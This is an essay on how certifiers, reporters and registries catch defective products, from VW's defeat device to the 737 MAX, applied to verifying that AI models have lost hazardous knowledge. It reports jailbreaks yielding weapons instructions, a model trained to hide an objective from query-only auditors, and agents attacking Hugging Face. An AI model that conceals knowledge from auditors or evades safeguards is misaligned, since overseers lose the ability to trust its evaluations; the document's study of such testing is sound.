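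TÜV Austria, one of the bodies *Radar* filmed, disputed the programme's account in its *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014). It said it had made only a preliminary review of the documents, raised 14 objections and handed the list to the reporters on camera. The list was visible in the broadcast for about twenty seconds, but the narrator never mentioned it. TÜV Austria said a full assessment would have taken at least 80 working hours, with site audits and an outside expert, and that the reporters never commissioned one and ignored several requests for a sample. According to *Radar*'s *Reactie*, BSI, a British body, complained that the programme had filmed it at a training course and used less than three minutes of footage from three days.

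Later accounts don't even agree on how many bodies the net fooled. Lenzer's article refers to "companies", whereas PMLive mentions only one.

TÜV Austria's list seriously weakens the claim that the net was about to get a CE mark. But the three objections TÜV Austria considered most important all concerned missing or inadequate documents, and its own expert said on camera that the faults were mostly errors of form. A more patient forger could have corrected these faults. The request for a sample was a better safeguard, since anyone who handled the net might have recognised it.

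Neither hoax produced a certificate, so neither can show how often a notified body certifies a dangerous device. To find out, the reporters would have had to forge clinical data and complete the certification process, which would have cost more and carried greater legal risk.

### What reporters contribute

Carreyrou's sources each knew part of the story. Rosendorff knew how the laboratory worked, Shultz and Cheung had seen failed quality checks, and doctors in Arizona had patients with implausible results. A reporter can check their accounts against each other before anyone has to testify in public. The Implant Files used the same approach on a much larger scale. More than 250 journalists and data specialists filed over 1,500 public records requests and collected more than 8 million documents on devices, according to ICIJ's *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On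 Safety*.

Publicity also makes it harder for an authority to stay silent. Thakur's first emails about Ranbaxy went unanswered, but the Dutch health minister had to answer questions in parliament the day after *Radar*'s first broadcast. She called the programme's findings completely unacceptable and praised journalists for repeatedly testing the system, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. She promised to look for further national measures, but warned that European rules would not allow an extra Dutch test for implants.

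The effect of this pressure is harder to judge. After the hip story, the European Commission acknowledged "some weaknesses" in its rules, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations*. But Team-NB's *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015) notes that the Commission had already proposed stricter rules on 26 September 2012, almost a month before the *Telegraph* published.

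Without a source or a laboratory, a reporter can do little more than notice, as Clapper did, that something seems wrong. CBS needed laboratories to prove its case against Lumber Liquidators. Reporters can't depend on official records instead. When a court ordered the Dutch government to give Schouten documents about devices, the government paid fines rather than hand them over.

### Asking chatbots dangerous questions

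Reporters can test an AI model much as Carreyrou tested Theranos, by using it as a customer would. In October 2025, *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (NBC News, 2025) described how NBC got around the safeguards of four OpenAI models and collected hundreds of answers that the models should have refused to give. Abdullahi (2025) says in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* that the answers included instructions for explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents. OpenAI responded that such requests break its usage policies and that it keeps improving its models' protections.

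The problem remained in July 2026. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, states that ChatGPT and other chatbots had given detailed and accurate instructions for biological weapons and poisons. According to the entry, OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not notify the authorities. The entry's text is AI-generated, so it is poor evidence that the instructions were accurate.

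It takes no expertise to establish that a safeguard has failed when a chatbot gives an answer its developer meant it to refuse. But a chatbot connected to the internet may have looked the answer up, in which case the answer reveals little about whether the model's weights contain hazardous knowledge. A refusal reveals even less, as SecureBio showed by testing one model with and without its safeguards.

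The models NBC tested included the two gpt-oss models, whose training data OpenAI says it filtered for biosecurity. If either model gave a correct, detailed answer on a filtered subject without internet access, that would be evidence that the filter had missed something. Because explosives were not the filter's main target, an answer about them would not be evidence of this.

The answer must also be correct, and most reporters can't judge that. Language models often produce fluent text even where their knowledge is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers from a model that has kept its hazardous knowledge convince a reporter 95% of the time, and answers from a model that has lost it do so 90% of the time. If the reporter first thought the two cases equally likely, a convincing answer should raise the probability that the knowledge remains from 50% to only about 51%. If a virologist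 instead judged the answers sound 80% of the time for the first model and 10% of the time for the second, a favourable verdict would raise the probability from 50% to about 89%.

Ideally the virologist would not know which model wrote each answer, and some answers would come from a model known to lack the knowledge. Otherwise technical vocabulary might impress her too much. The newspaper would have to withhold both the questions and the answers, so its readers would have to trust her judgment. Carreyrou, by contrast, could publish his blood results without endangering anyone.

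### Giving a certifier a model that should fail

If anyone starts certifying that AI models have lost hazardous knowledge, reporters could adapt the hip test by submitting a model that they know still has the knowledge and seeing whether it passes. Nobody appears to have tried this.

In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, submitted 20 fictitious products to Energy Star, the government's energy-efficiency label. Energy Star certified 15 of them, including an alarm clock that supposedly ran on petrol. The scheme had relied largely on manufacturers' claims, and it began requiring independent certification the following year.

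For AI, the tester could start with an open-weight model that scores well on questions about a hazardous subject, and train it to refuse them or answer them wrongly. A brief relearning test before submission would confirm that the knowledge was still there. Because the original model is already public, the exercise would not release any new hazardous knowledge. The tester would then submit the altered model under the name of an invented developer and claim that unlearning had removed the knowledge. A certifier that only asked the model questions might well pass it.

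The tester should also submit some models that really lack the hazardous knowledge, such as ones trained from scratch on carefully filtered data. Without them, a certifier that failed every model would get a perfect score. One or two defective models would not be enough, because a certifier that misses a fifth of them still has about an 11% chance of catching ten in a row (0.8¹⁰). To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%, the tester would need to see the certifier catch 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

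AI researchers have run a similar test among themselves. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. With so few teams, differences in skill might explain the result, but it is still worrying for a certifier that can only query a model.

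Few newsrooms could build these models without help from a laboratory. A regulator could pay for the work and send disguised models to certifiers every year without warning. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of concealment its designers had thought of. The BMJ and the *Telegraph* chose a hip with a defect that surgeons already understood. A certifier that learned to reject all-metal hips could still have approved an implant with an undiscovered fault.

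## Accidents and patterns of harm

Reporters from the BMJ and the *Telegraph* could base their fake hip on DePuy's because the real one had already harmed patients. Users often expose a defect by getting hurt, even if nobody was looking for it. They suffer most of the harm, and how many are hurt before anyone acts depends a good deal on who is counting the injuries.

### PIP's breast implants

The French firm PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and sold them around the world for almost two decades, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). It paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system. TÜV's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined an implant or the purchase records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that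 he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

Breast implants of every brand sometimes rupture, so a surgeon who removed a burst one had little reason to suspect fraud. In the late 2000s, French surgeons began reporting unusually many ruptures of PIP implants. Inspectors from the French medicines agency went to the factory in March 2010 and found silicone that no authority had approved for implants. France stopped sales that month. By then, roughly 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

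A British expert group later estimated that PIP breast implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, and that the difference was detectable within five years of surgery. A complete count of ruptures by brand could therefore have exposed PIP years earlier. France kept no such count, and Britain had closed its breast implant registry in 2006.

Thousands of women sued TÜV, which maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) largely supported that position. Under the rules of the time, a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the maker's business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once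 evidence suggested that a device might not comply. Elisabeth Schmitt, the patient in that case, had argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Certifiers therefore had no general duty to read the records that could contain the evidence they were required to act on.

French courts were eventually harder on TÜV. A court found it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. A TÜV subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw-material records. The judges reasoned that further investigation might have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, according to Jones Day (2019). In 2021 another appeal court called this shortfall an "obvious discrepancy" and ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women (DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)).

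Other appeal courts reached very different conclusions that year, and the highest court had to take up the matter again, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) recounts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites rulings from 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for. The maker's fraud may not excuse the certifier if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. These rulings give certifiers a financial reason to inspect more thoroughly, though they came more than a decade too late to protect the women who received the implants.

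### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had put larger engines on this version of its old 737, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

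On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than 20 times, until it crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence of faults brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

The FAA had certified the aircraft without seeing some of the most important evidence. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six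 internal documents, and at least four of the employees it had authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

The FAA also reviewed a weaker version of MCAS than the one that flew. In March 2016, Boeing gave the software more power over the tail at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing never repeated its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

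The certificate was still valid. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* reports that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

The day before that crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told them which switches would cut power to the part that MCAS was moving. The captain wrote down the warning messages afterwards but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned what had saved the flight.

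In December 2018 FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Even assuming that 99 in 100 pilots would respond correctly, they predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft. But the estimate implied little short-term danger. If every aircraft faced the same risk each year, the roughly 300 in service between the two crashes together had only about a 1% chance of another crash in that time. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more. In February 2019 the agency described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

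The second crash, less than a month later, strongly suggests that the assumption about pilots was wrong. The simulator test would have been a good reason to doubt that assumption, but Boeing kept the result to itself, which made the first accident less informative than it should have been.

### The DePuy hip

The ASR was an artificial hip in which metal moved against metal. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, made and sold it in two versions, a full replacement and a "resurfacing" version that capped the patient's own thighbone. Australia approved both after an assessment by BSI, the British certifier that *Radar* later filmed.

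Australia also had a national registry of joint replacements, which recorded each patient's implant and any repeat operation, or revision. According to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, the registry reported a raised revision rate for the resurfacing version in 2006, though not yet a statistically significant one. By September 2007 the rate was significant and at least double the normal one, and the registry told the regulator. A year later it reported the full replacement as well. DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia in December 2009. It recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after Britain's registry found that 12% to 13% of patients needed a revision within five years.

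The regulator also had evidence from the individual case reports that manufacturers must submit. Before the withdrawal, Johnson & Johnson had sent it only 69, although about 5,500 Australians had the hips. The company sent 332 more in the following 15 months or so, too late to spare anyone the operation.

Unlike such reports, a registry records how many patients received each implant and lets researchers compare it with others. *Five-Year Results of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, a study of the Australian registry's data, covered 4,406 operations with the full replacement. Within five years, 9.3% of the patients needed another operation, against 3.4% for other conventional hips, as quoted in DangerousDrugs.us' *2011 Australian Joint Registry Finds 10% Revision Rate for DePuy ASR* (2013).

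Suppose a surgeon has given 30 patients the ASR. At these rates, about three will need a revision within five years. But a surgeon who uses ordinary hips also has about an 8% chance of seeing three or more revisions among 30 patients, so three could easily be bad luck. A registry with 1,000 ASR patients would see about 93 revisions where it expected 34. The standard deviation of the expected number is √(1,000 × 0.034 × 0.966), or about 5.7, so the excess is more than ten standard deviations, which is too large for chance to explain. Thirty-three surgeons with 30 patients each would together have almost the same data, but if they didn't share their results, none of them would see a clear signal.

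The registry could not stop sales. The regulator's expert advisers suspected that the hip was merely difficult to implant, and DePuy agreed to train surgeons. The advisers then did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009. One woman received her implant in November 2008, 14 months after the registry's warning, and identified the cause of her illness only when she saw a television programme. Caution was not unreasonable, since a high revision rate may reflect the patients or the surgery. The regulator and its experts had removed 15 of the 76 devices that the registry had flagged. But the delay seriously harmed patients, and the Senate committee that investigated thought both the regulator and the company too slow.

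The three products had very different tolls by the time sales or flights stopped:

| Product | Time in use | People exposed or harmed |
|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | Almost two decades | Roughly 300,000 women had them; nobody knows how many had ruptured |
| 737 MAX | 22 months | 346 people on board the two aircraft died |
| DePuy ASR | About seven years | 93,000 patients worldwide had them; at the British rate, over 11,000 would need a revision within five years |

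### When harm reveals a defect

Harm can expose a defect if it is frequent enough to stand out from bad luck, people notice it, they can trace it to the product, and somebody combines the records. PIP went undetected for so long mainly because nobody combined the records. The ASR met all these conditions in Australia, and its problem showed up within about four years of the first operation.

Very strong evidence on one condition can make up for weakness on another. Crashes were rare, even for the 737 MAX, but investigators recovered the flight recorders and could see what MCAS had done. They suspected MCAS almost immediately after the first crash. An investigator could not have learned as much from a single ruptured implant without visiting the factory.

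Hazardous knowledge left in an AI model would meet all of these conditions poorly. Serious misuse would probably be rare. Suppose the leftover knowledge adds a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills many people. Five years would then have a 95% chance of passing without one. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the knowledge remained or was gone should, after five years without an attack, still put the chance that it remains at about 49%. The clean record would barely change their estimate, and the first clear evidence that the knowledge remained could be an attack that kills many people.

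People might notice the harm without recognising it as an attack. In 1984 members of a religious commune contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Investigators found the real cause a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused his own aides. They needed insiders to trace the illness to the attackers. If the attackers had used an AI model, investigators would also have had to trace the attack to the model.

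Police can trace an attack to a model more easily when they have the attacker's devices. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet. Even with such records, it would be hard to prove that a model's knowledge had made an attack possible, because the same information might be available elsewhere and an attacker might use several models, a search engine and a textbook. Investigators would still have to test the model to find out whether its weights held knowledge the developer said it had removed.

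### Logs of hosted models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log users' questions and the model's answers, and could search those logs for correct answers on subjects the model should know nothing about. This might reveal residual knowledge before anyone got hurt, much as a record of the first Lion Air crew's use of the switches might have warned the second crew.

Dangerous conversations are hard to find because they are so rare. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, and users extract hazardous knowledge in ten of them. An automatic filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless conversations would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. Experts would have to read more than 1,000 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one. They could narrow the search by looking for accounts that keep returning to the subject, but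 a careful user could spread the questions over many accounts.

Logs also have gaps, because some business customers have agreements under which the developer does not store their conversations. And a log is useful only if somebody reads it in time. OpenAI, for example, learned of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

A developer has no logs from a downloaded model and can't warn its users individually, the way DePuy could warn patients through their surgeons. New York's governor acknowledged part of this problem when signing the state's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI. If an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

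### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow only 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

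Suppose a developer runs a relearning test on a model it has already released and finds that the hazardous knowledge comes back. As far as the developer can tell, nobody has misused that knowledge. The deadlines apply only if this discovery counts as an incident, and it probably doesn't.

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists four kinds of incident. Three require harm: unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A model that merely retains hazardous knowledge fits none of these categories. Legislators chose this deliberately, as amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm",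 according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York moved in the same direction. An earlier version of its bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered incidents, such as a critical failure of technical controls, that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A failed data filter might have counted as such a failure, though this would have been open to dispute. The final law follows California's definitions closely and, like California's, excludes risks from publicly accessible information (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*), which gives a developer a second argument for not reporting an incident.

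That fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. According to the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, timely reports will help the government monitor any advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. A report of a death comes rather late for that purpose, because the capability has already caused harm.

American law treats ordinary consumer goods more strictly. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, such as a fire risk from a coffee pot's heating element, must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, even if nobody has been hurt.

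One argument for the narrower rule is that evaluators often find worrying behaviour in AI models, and an agency that received every such result might miss the important ones, as the Australian regulator fell behind on the implants its registry had flagged. But the state could solve this by requiring a report only if a brief relearning test restored, say, half of the lost score in a subject that the developer had publicly said it removed.

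Other legal duties may bring some cases to light. Large developers must send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, usually every three months, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. These summaries could include a discovery about residual knowledge, but they need not cover the public's use of the model. SB 53's ban on false statements would also apply if the developer kept claiming that the knowledge was gone.

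The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) will let members of the public report incidents too. An outside laboratory that found hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model could try this route, but it would have to explain why its finding met the same definition of a critical safety incident.

Even reports that qualify may not help outsiders find a pattern. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and LawAI notes that the public might not be able to see them. The office will publish an anonymised summary once a year, but readers may not learn from it which model caused an incident. Australian surgeons, by contrast, could look up the ASR by name in their registry's annual report.

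### What developers publish about misuse

The closest thing to a public registry of AI misuse is the reports that developers publish voluntarily. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. In February 2026 it said three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

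The last case shows what pooled records can reveal. Each account on its own might have looked like an ordinary heavy user's, and only someone who could compare thousands of accounts would have seen the connection. No victim, journalist or police force had the data to do this.

But these publications are more like the 69 reports that Johnson & Johnson submitted than the registry that exposed the problem with its hip implant. The developer decides which cases to publish, and it obviously prefers those in which it caught the culprit. It seldom states how many conversations it searched or how many offenders it thinks it missed, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse or compare one company's model with another's. A rise in published cases could mean more misuse or just better detection.

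Unsystematic reports can still be valuable, as doctors' case reports were in most of the drug withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. But those doctors typically did not work for the manufacturer, whereas the people who write a misuse report work for the company whose safeguards failed.

The published cases are also limited in subject. Most involve hacking, fraud and propaganda, where misuse is common and leaves victims who complain. None appears to describe a user extracting knowledge that a developer said it had removed. A developer could add such cases by having biologists review flagged conversations, then publishing the number of conversations reviewed and the number of correct answers found, but none of the content. It could do this only for the models it hosts. OpenAI, for example, would have no conversations to review if someone extracted the same knowledge from gpt-oss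 on a private computer.

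## Independent tests of certified cars and security chips

A product defect can also harm people without leaving a victim who could complain. Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, and these gases contribute to lung disease. Thiruvengadam's *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* cites an estimate by MIT researchers of at least 1,200 premature deaths in Europe. No doctor could have traced any of those deaths to a Volkswagen. The defect came to light because engineers outside the company measured the exhaust on the road.

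### Three diesel cars in California

Engineers at West Virginia University tested diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that researches vehicle emissions. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's diesels had always passed American tests, even though the limits were stricter. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, and nobody had asked the engineers to look for fraud. John German, who commissioned the university's tests, hoped the data would help improve European diesels, according to LSA Magazine (2016).

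The ICCT requested proposals in November 2012, and the team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 between March and May 2013. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that all three were certified to the same federal limit and showed no fault codes. The team fitted the cars with portable instruments, about the size of a couple of shoeboxes according to WVU Today, and drove them on five routes: a Los Angeles highway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a road up and down a mountain.

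The two Volkswagens also underwent the official test in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator. In this test, a car stands on rollers while its driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The limit was 0.044 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
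| Passat | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on the mountain route (about 10 times) |

German at first thought the car was malfunctioning. The team suspected its own equipment and kept recalibrating it, but got the same results. It also tested the Passat in CARB's laboratory, using the portable instruments alongside the laboratory's own.

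Ordinary explanations did not fit well either. Diesels usually emit more nitrogen oxides just after a cold start, but the official test includes a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions on the road. The Jetta's emissions rose while it burned soot out of its particle filter, but by 90% at most, which could not account for a 15-fold excess. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It dropped below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its equipment could evidently clean the exhaust outside a laboratory at least some of the time.

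The BMW served as a comparison because it covered the same routes with the same instruments and, like the Passat, treated its exhaust by injecting a urea solution. If the instruments had read too high, or if no diesel could meet the limit in real traffic, the BMW should have failed in the cities too. But the comparison was loose. The BMW was about a tonne heavier than the Passat and had a larger engine, and it had no laboratory results to compare with its road results. Its failure on the mountain also showed that a car can exceed the limit tenfold on one difficult route for reasons that may be innocent, although the Volkswagens exceeded the limit on all five routes.

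Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars, which they called Vehicles A, B and C. Thiruvengadam, who was on the team, says the university "did not find any defeat devices" and that data from three vehicles could not have been enough to identify one. A badly designed exhaust system might have produced the same results.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

The team presented its data at a workshop on 30 March 2014, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). It submitted the final report on 15 May. Volkswagen recognised its cars even though they were not named. Oliver Schmidt, in charge of the company's environmental compliance in the United States, wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest."

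CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking Volkswagen why the road and laboratory results differed. In December 2014 the company announced a voluntary recall, which it claimed would fix the problem. German observes that Volkswagen could have removed the defeat device then without anyone knowing.

In its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that a software update from around 2014 made the defeat device better at recognising a test. The update used the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen's engineers had designed this feature before they heard about the university's results. They suspected that some customers' cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system and broke parts of it. The company told regulators and owners that the update would improve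 the cars.

CARB's questions became more specific, and its technicians began running test cycles they had designed without Volkswagen's involvement. The company could not explain the results, according to CARB's *California to Receive $153M in Final Settlement with Volkswagen*. It admitted what it had done only when the EPA and CARB refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale, according to Associated Press' *VW's US CEO to face tough questions in congressional hearing* (2015). Volkswagen engineers told CARB about the defeat device on 3 September 2015. Fifteen days later, the regulators made it public in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, which covers about 482,000 cars sold since 2008.

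The university could publish a discrepancy but had no power to make Volkswagen explain it, whereas CARB did, because no carmaker may sell a new car in California without CARB's approval. Even so, Volkswagen's admission came almost 16 months after the final report. Without a regulator willing to repeat the measurements and withhold a certificate, Volkswagen might have gone on blaming technical problems for years.

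Some of Volkswagen's engineers could have exposed the device much sooner. Several objected to it in 2006, and a supervisor told them, in effect, not to get caught. Apparently none of them went to a regulator before the university's tests. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

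### Finding the code

Exhaust measurements do not show what a car's software is doing, and Volkswagen's admission did not explain it in detail. Computer scientists from California and Germany worked out how the software worked over the course of a year, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017). They downloaded engine software from Volkswagen's maintenance website and from forums for car enthusiasts. Of the 900 versions they examined, about 400 contained a function for evading tests.

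The function compared the distance driven, speed and steering wheel position with as many as ten profiles of possible tests. If the readings matched a profile, it turned the emissions controls fully on. The code labelled it "acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. The researchers found a much simpler trick in the Fiat 500X, whose emissions controls ran for 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly as long as many official tests last.

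Anyone could get a copy of this code, but *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) explains why certifiers would probably have failed to catch the cheating by reading it. An engine computer can hold hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and it is very difficult to tell a normal setting for unusual driving conditions from one meant to cheat. Felix Domke, an independent researcher who found the relevant code, already knew he was looking for a defeat device. The code also doesn't show how much extra pollution a setting causes. Reading it was an excellent way to confirm the mechanism after road tests had revealed a problem.

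### Telling a defeat device from ordinary variation

The law allows some differences between the test and the road. A car may reduce its emissions controls if this is necessary for a cold start, for safety or to prevent damage to the engine or exhaust system. On a hard climb, for example, full controls might burn out the catalyst, which could be part of the reason for the BMW's result on the mountain. A defeat device makes emissions worse in normal driving without any such reason.

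Bernard and colleagues, writing for the ICCT, describe a way to distinguish the two. The tester first uses roadside sensors and existing data to choose a suspicious model, then runs inexpensive tests to check that the car passes the official test but pollutes more on the road. The tester then adds more sensors, both before and after the exhaust treatment, to see which part of the system has changed. Where possible, the sensors should be independent of the car's own computer, because connecting to it might set off the defeat device.

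In the main experiments, the tester then changes the road tests step by step towards the official conditions, and the laboratory tests towards those of ordinary driving. Ideally the tester changes only one condition at a time, such as air temperature, engine temperature or the pattern of speeds. Ordinary variation in emissions should be repeatable and have a physical explanation. A sudden jump without such an explanation is suspicious, especially if emissions stay high after the official conditions return.

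They tried the method on two Mercedes C-Class diesels. One passed the official test with 15% to spare. The other emitted 8.3 times the limit in normal driving in cool weather, and 20 times the limit in a laboratory test that combined a warm engine, air at 0°C and more realistic city driving.

In the most telling experiment, a driver took a car around the same circuit 14 times. Emissions rose once the engine had warmed up, although warm engines normally emit less. American diesels restarted while hot, for example, emit on average only 15% as much as after a cold start. From the tenth lap, the car also injected less urea solution per lap, even though the driving conditions and the engine's raw emissions had hardly changed. Bernard and colleagues suspect a timer or a limit on total urea use. A single drive through a city could not have shown this, because the traffic and road would also have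 varied.

The final step is to ask the manufacturer for an explanation. The ICCT skipped this step because third parties have no power to demand answers, so its findings about the Mercedes cars remain suspicions. European governments had that power but made little use of it. After the Volkswagen scandal, Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit, by a factor of more than six on average. The manufacturers replied that their cars qualified for the exemptions. German calls most of their justifications "bogus" from an engineering point of view, but European regulators had no detailed guidance for rejecting them, so the measurements showed that the cars polluted but couldn't settle whether they broke the law.

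### A flaw in certified security chips

Volkswagen deceived its certifiers. In the case of Infineon, a German chipmaker, the certifiers seem to have missed an honest mistake.

Infineon makes secure elements, small chips that store secret keys and are meant to protect them even from someone holding the device. Bank cards and passports contain them, as do YubiKeys, small devices that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. Manufacturers submit secure elements for evaluation under an international scheme called Common Criteria. An accredited laboratory examines the chip and tries to break its security, and a government body then issues the certificate.

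In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small company in Montpellier, published a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software that could let an attacker copy a secret key. Roche estimates in *EUCLEAK* (2024) that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and gone through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the scheme.

The evaluators had better access than Roche did, since they can read the software's source code. There were also enough evaluations. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Either the chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent, and both are likely. Many of them covered successive versions of the same software. Roche also quotes a 2020 research paper that says specialists considered the underlying technique safe, so many evaluators could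 have had the same reason not to look there.

Roche told Infineon, the affected manufacturers and the French and German authorities in April 2024, more than four months before he published. Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, was already replacing Infineon's software with its own and released the new version in May. Infineon had a working repair by July and offered Roche a repaired chip to test. He declined and left the testing to the evaluation laboratories, because without the source code he could hardly confirm that the repair matched Infineon's description.

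The security firm NCC Group later reproduced the attack in two weeks (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). Roche's own project had taken two years. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software and was still analysing other products. The agency had already determined that the German identity card was not vulnerable.

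An earlier failure of this kind became public in 2017, when academic researchers published ROCA, a flaw in how certified Infineon chips generated another kind of key. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards. ROCA was more serious in one respect, because an attacker needed only the public half of a key and not physical access to the card.

### What made these tests work

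Neither West Virginia University nor NinjaLab needed the makers' permission. The university tested ordinary cars, two of which already had more than 15,000 miles on them, and NinjaLab used chips and security keys that anyone could order. The makers therefore could not prepare special samples, as Daihatsu did for its crash tests, or forbid publication by contract. Nobody can buy a copy of a closed AI model the way they can buy a car or a chip.

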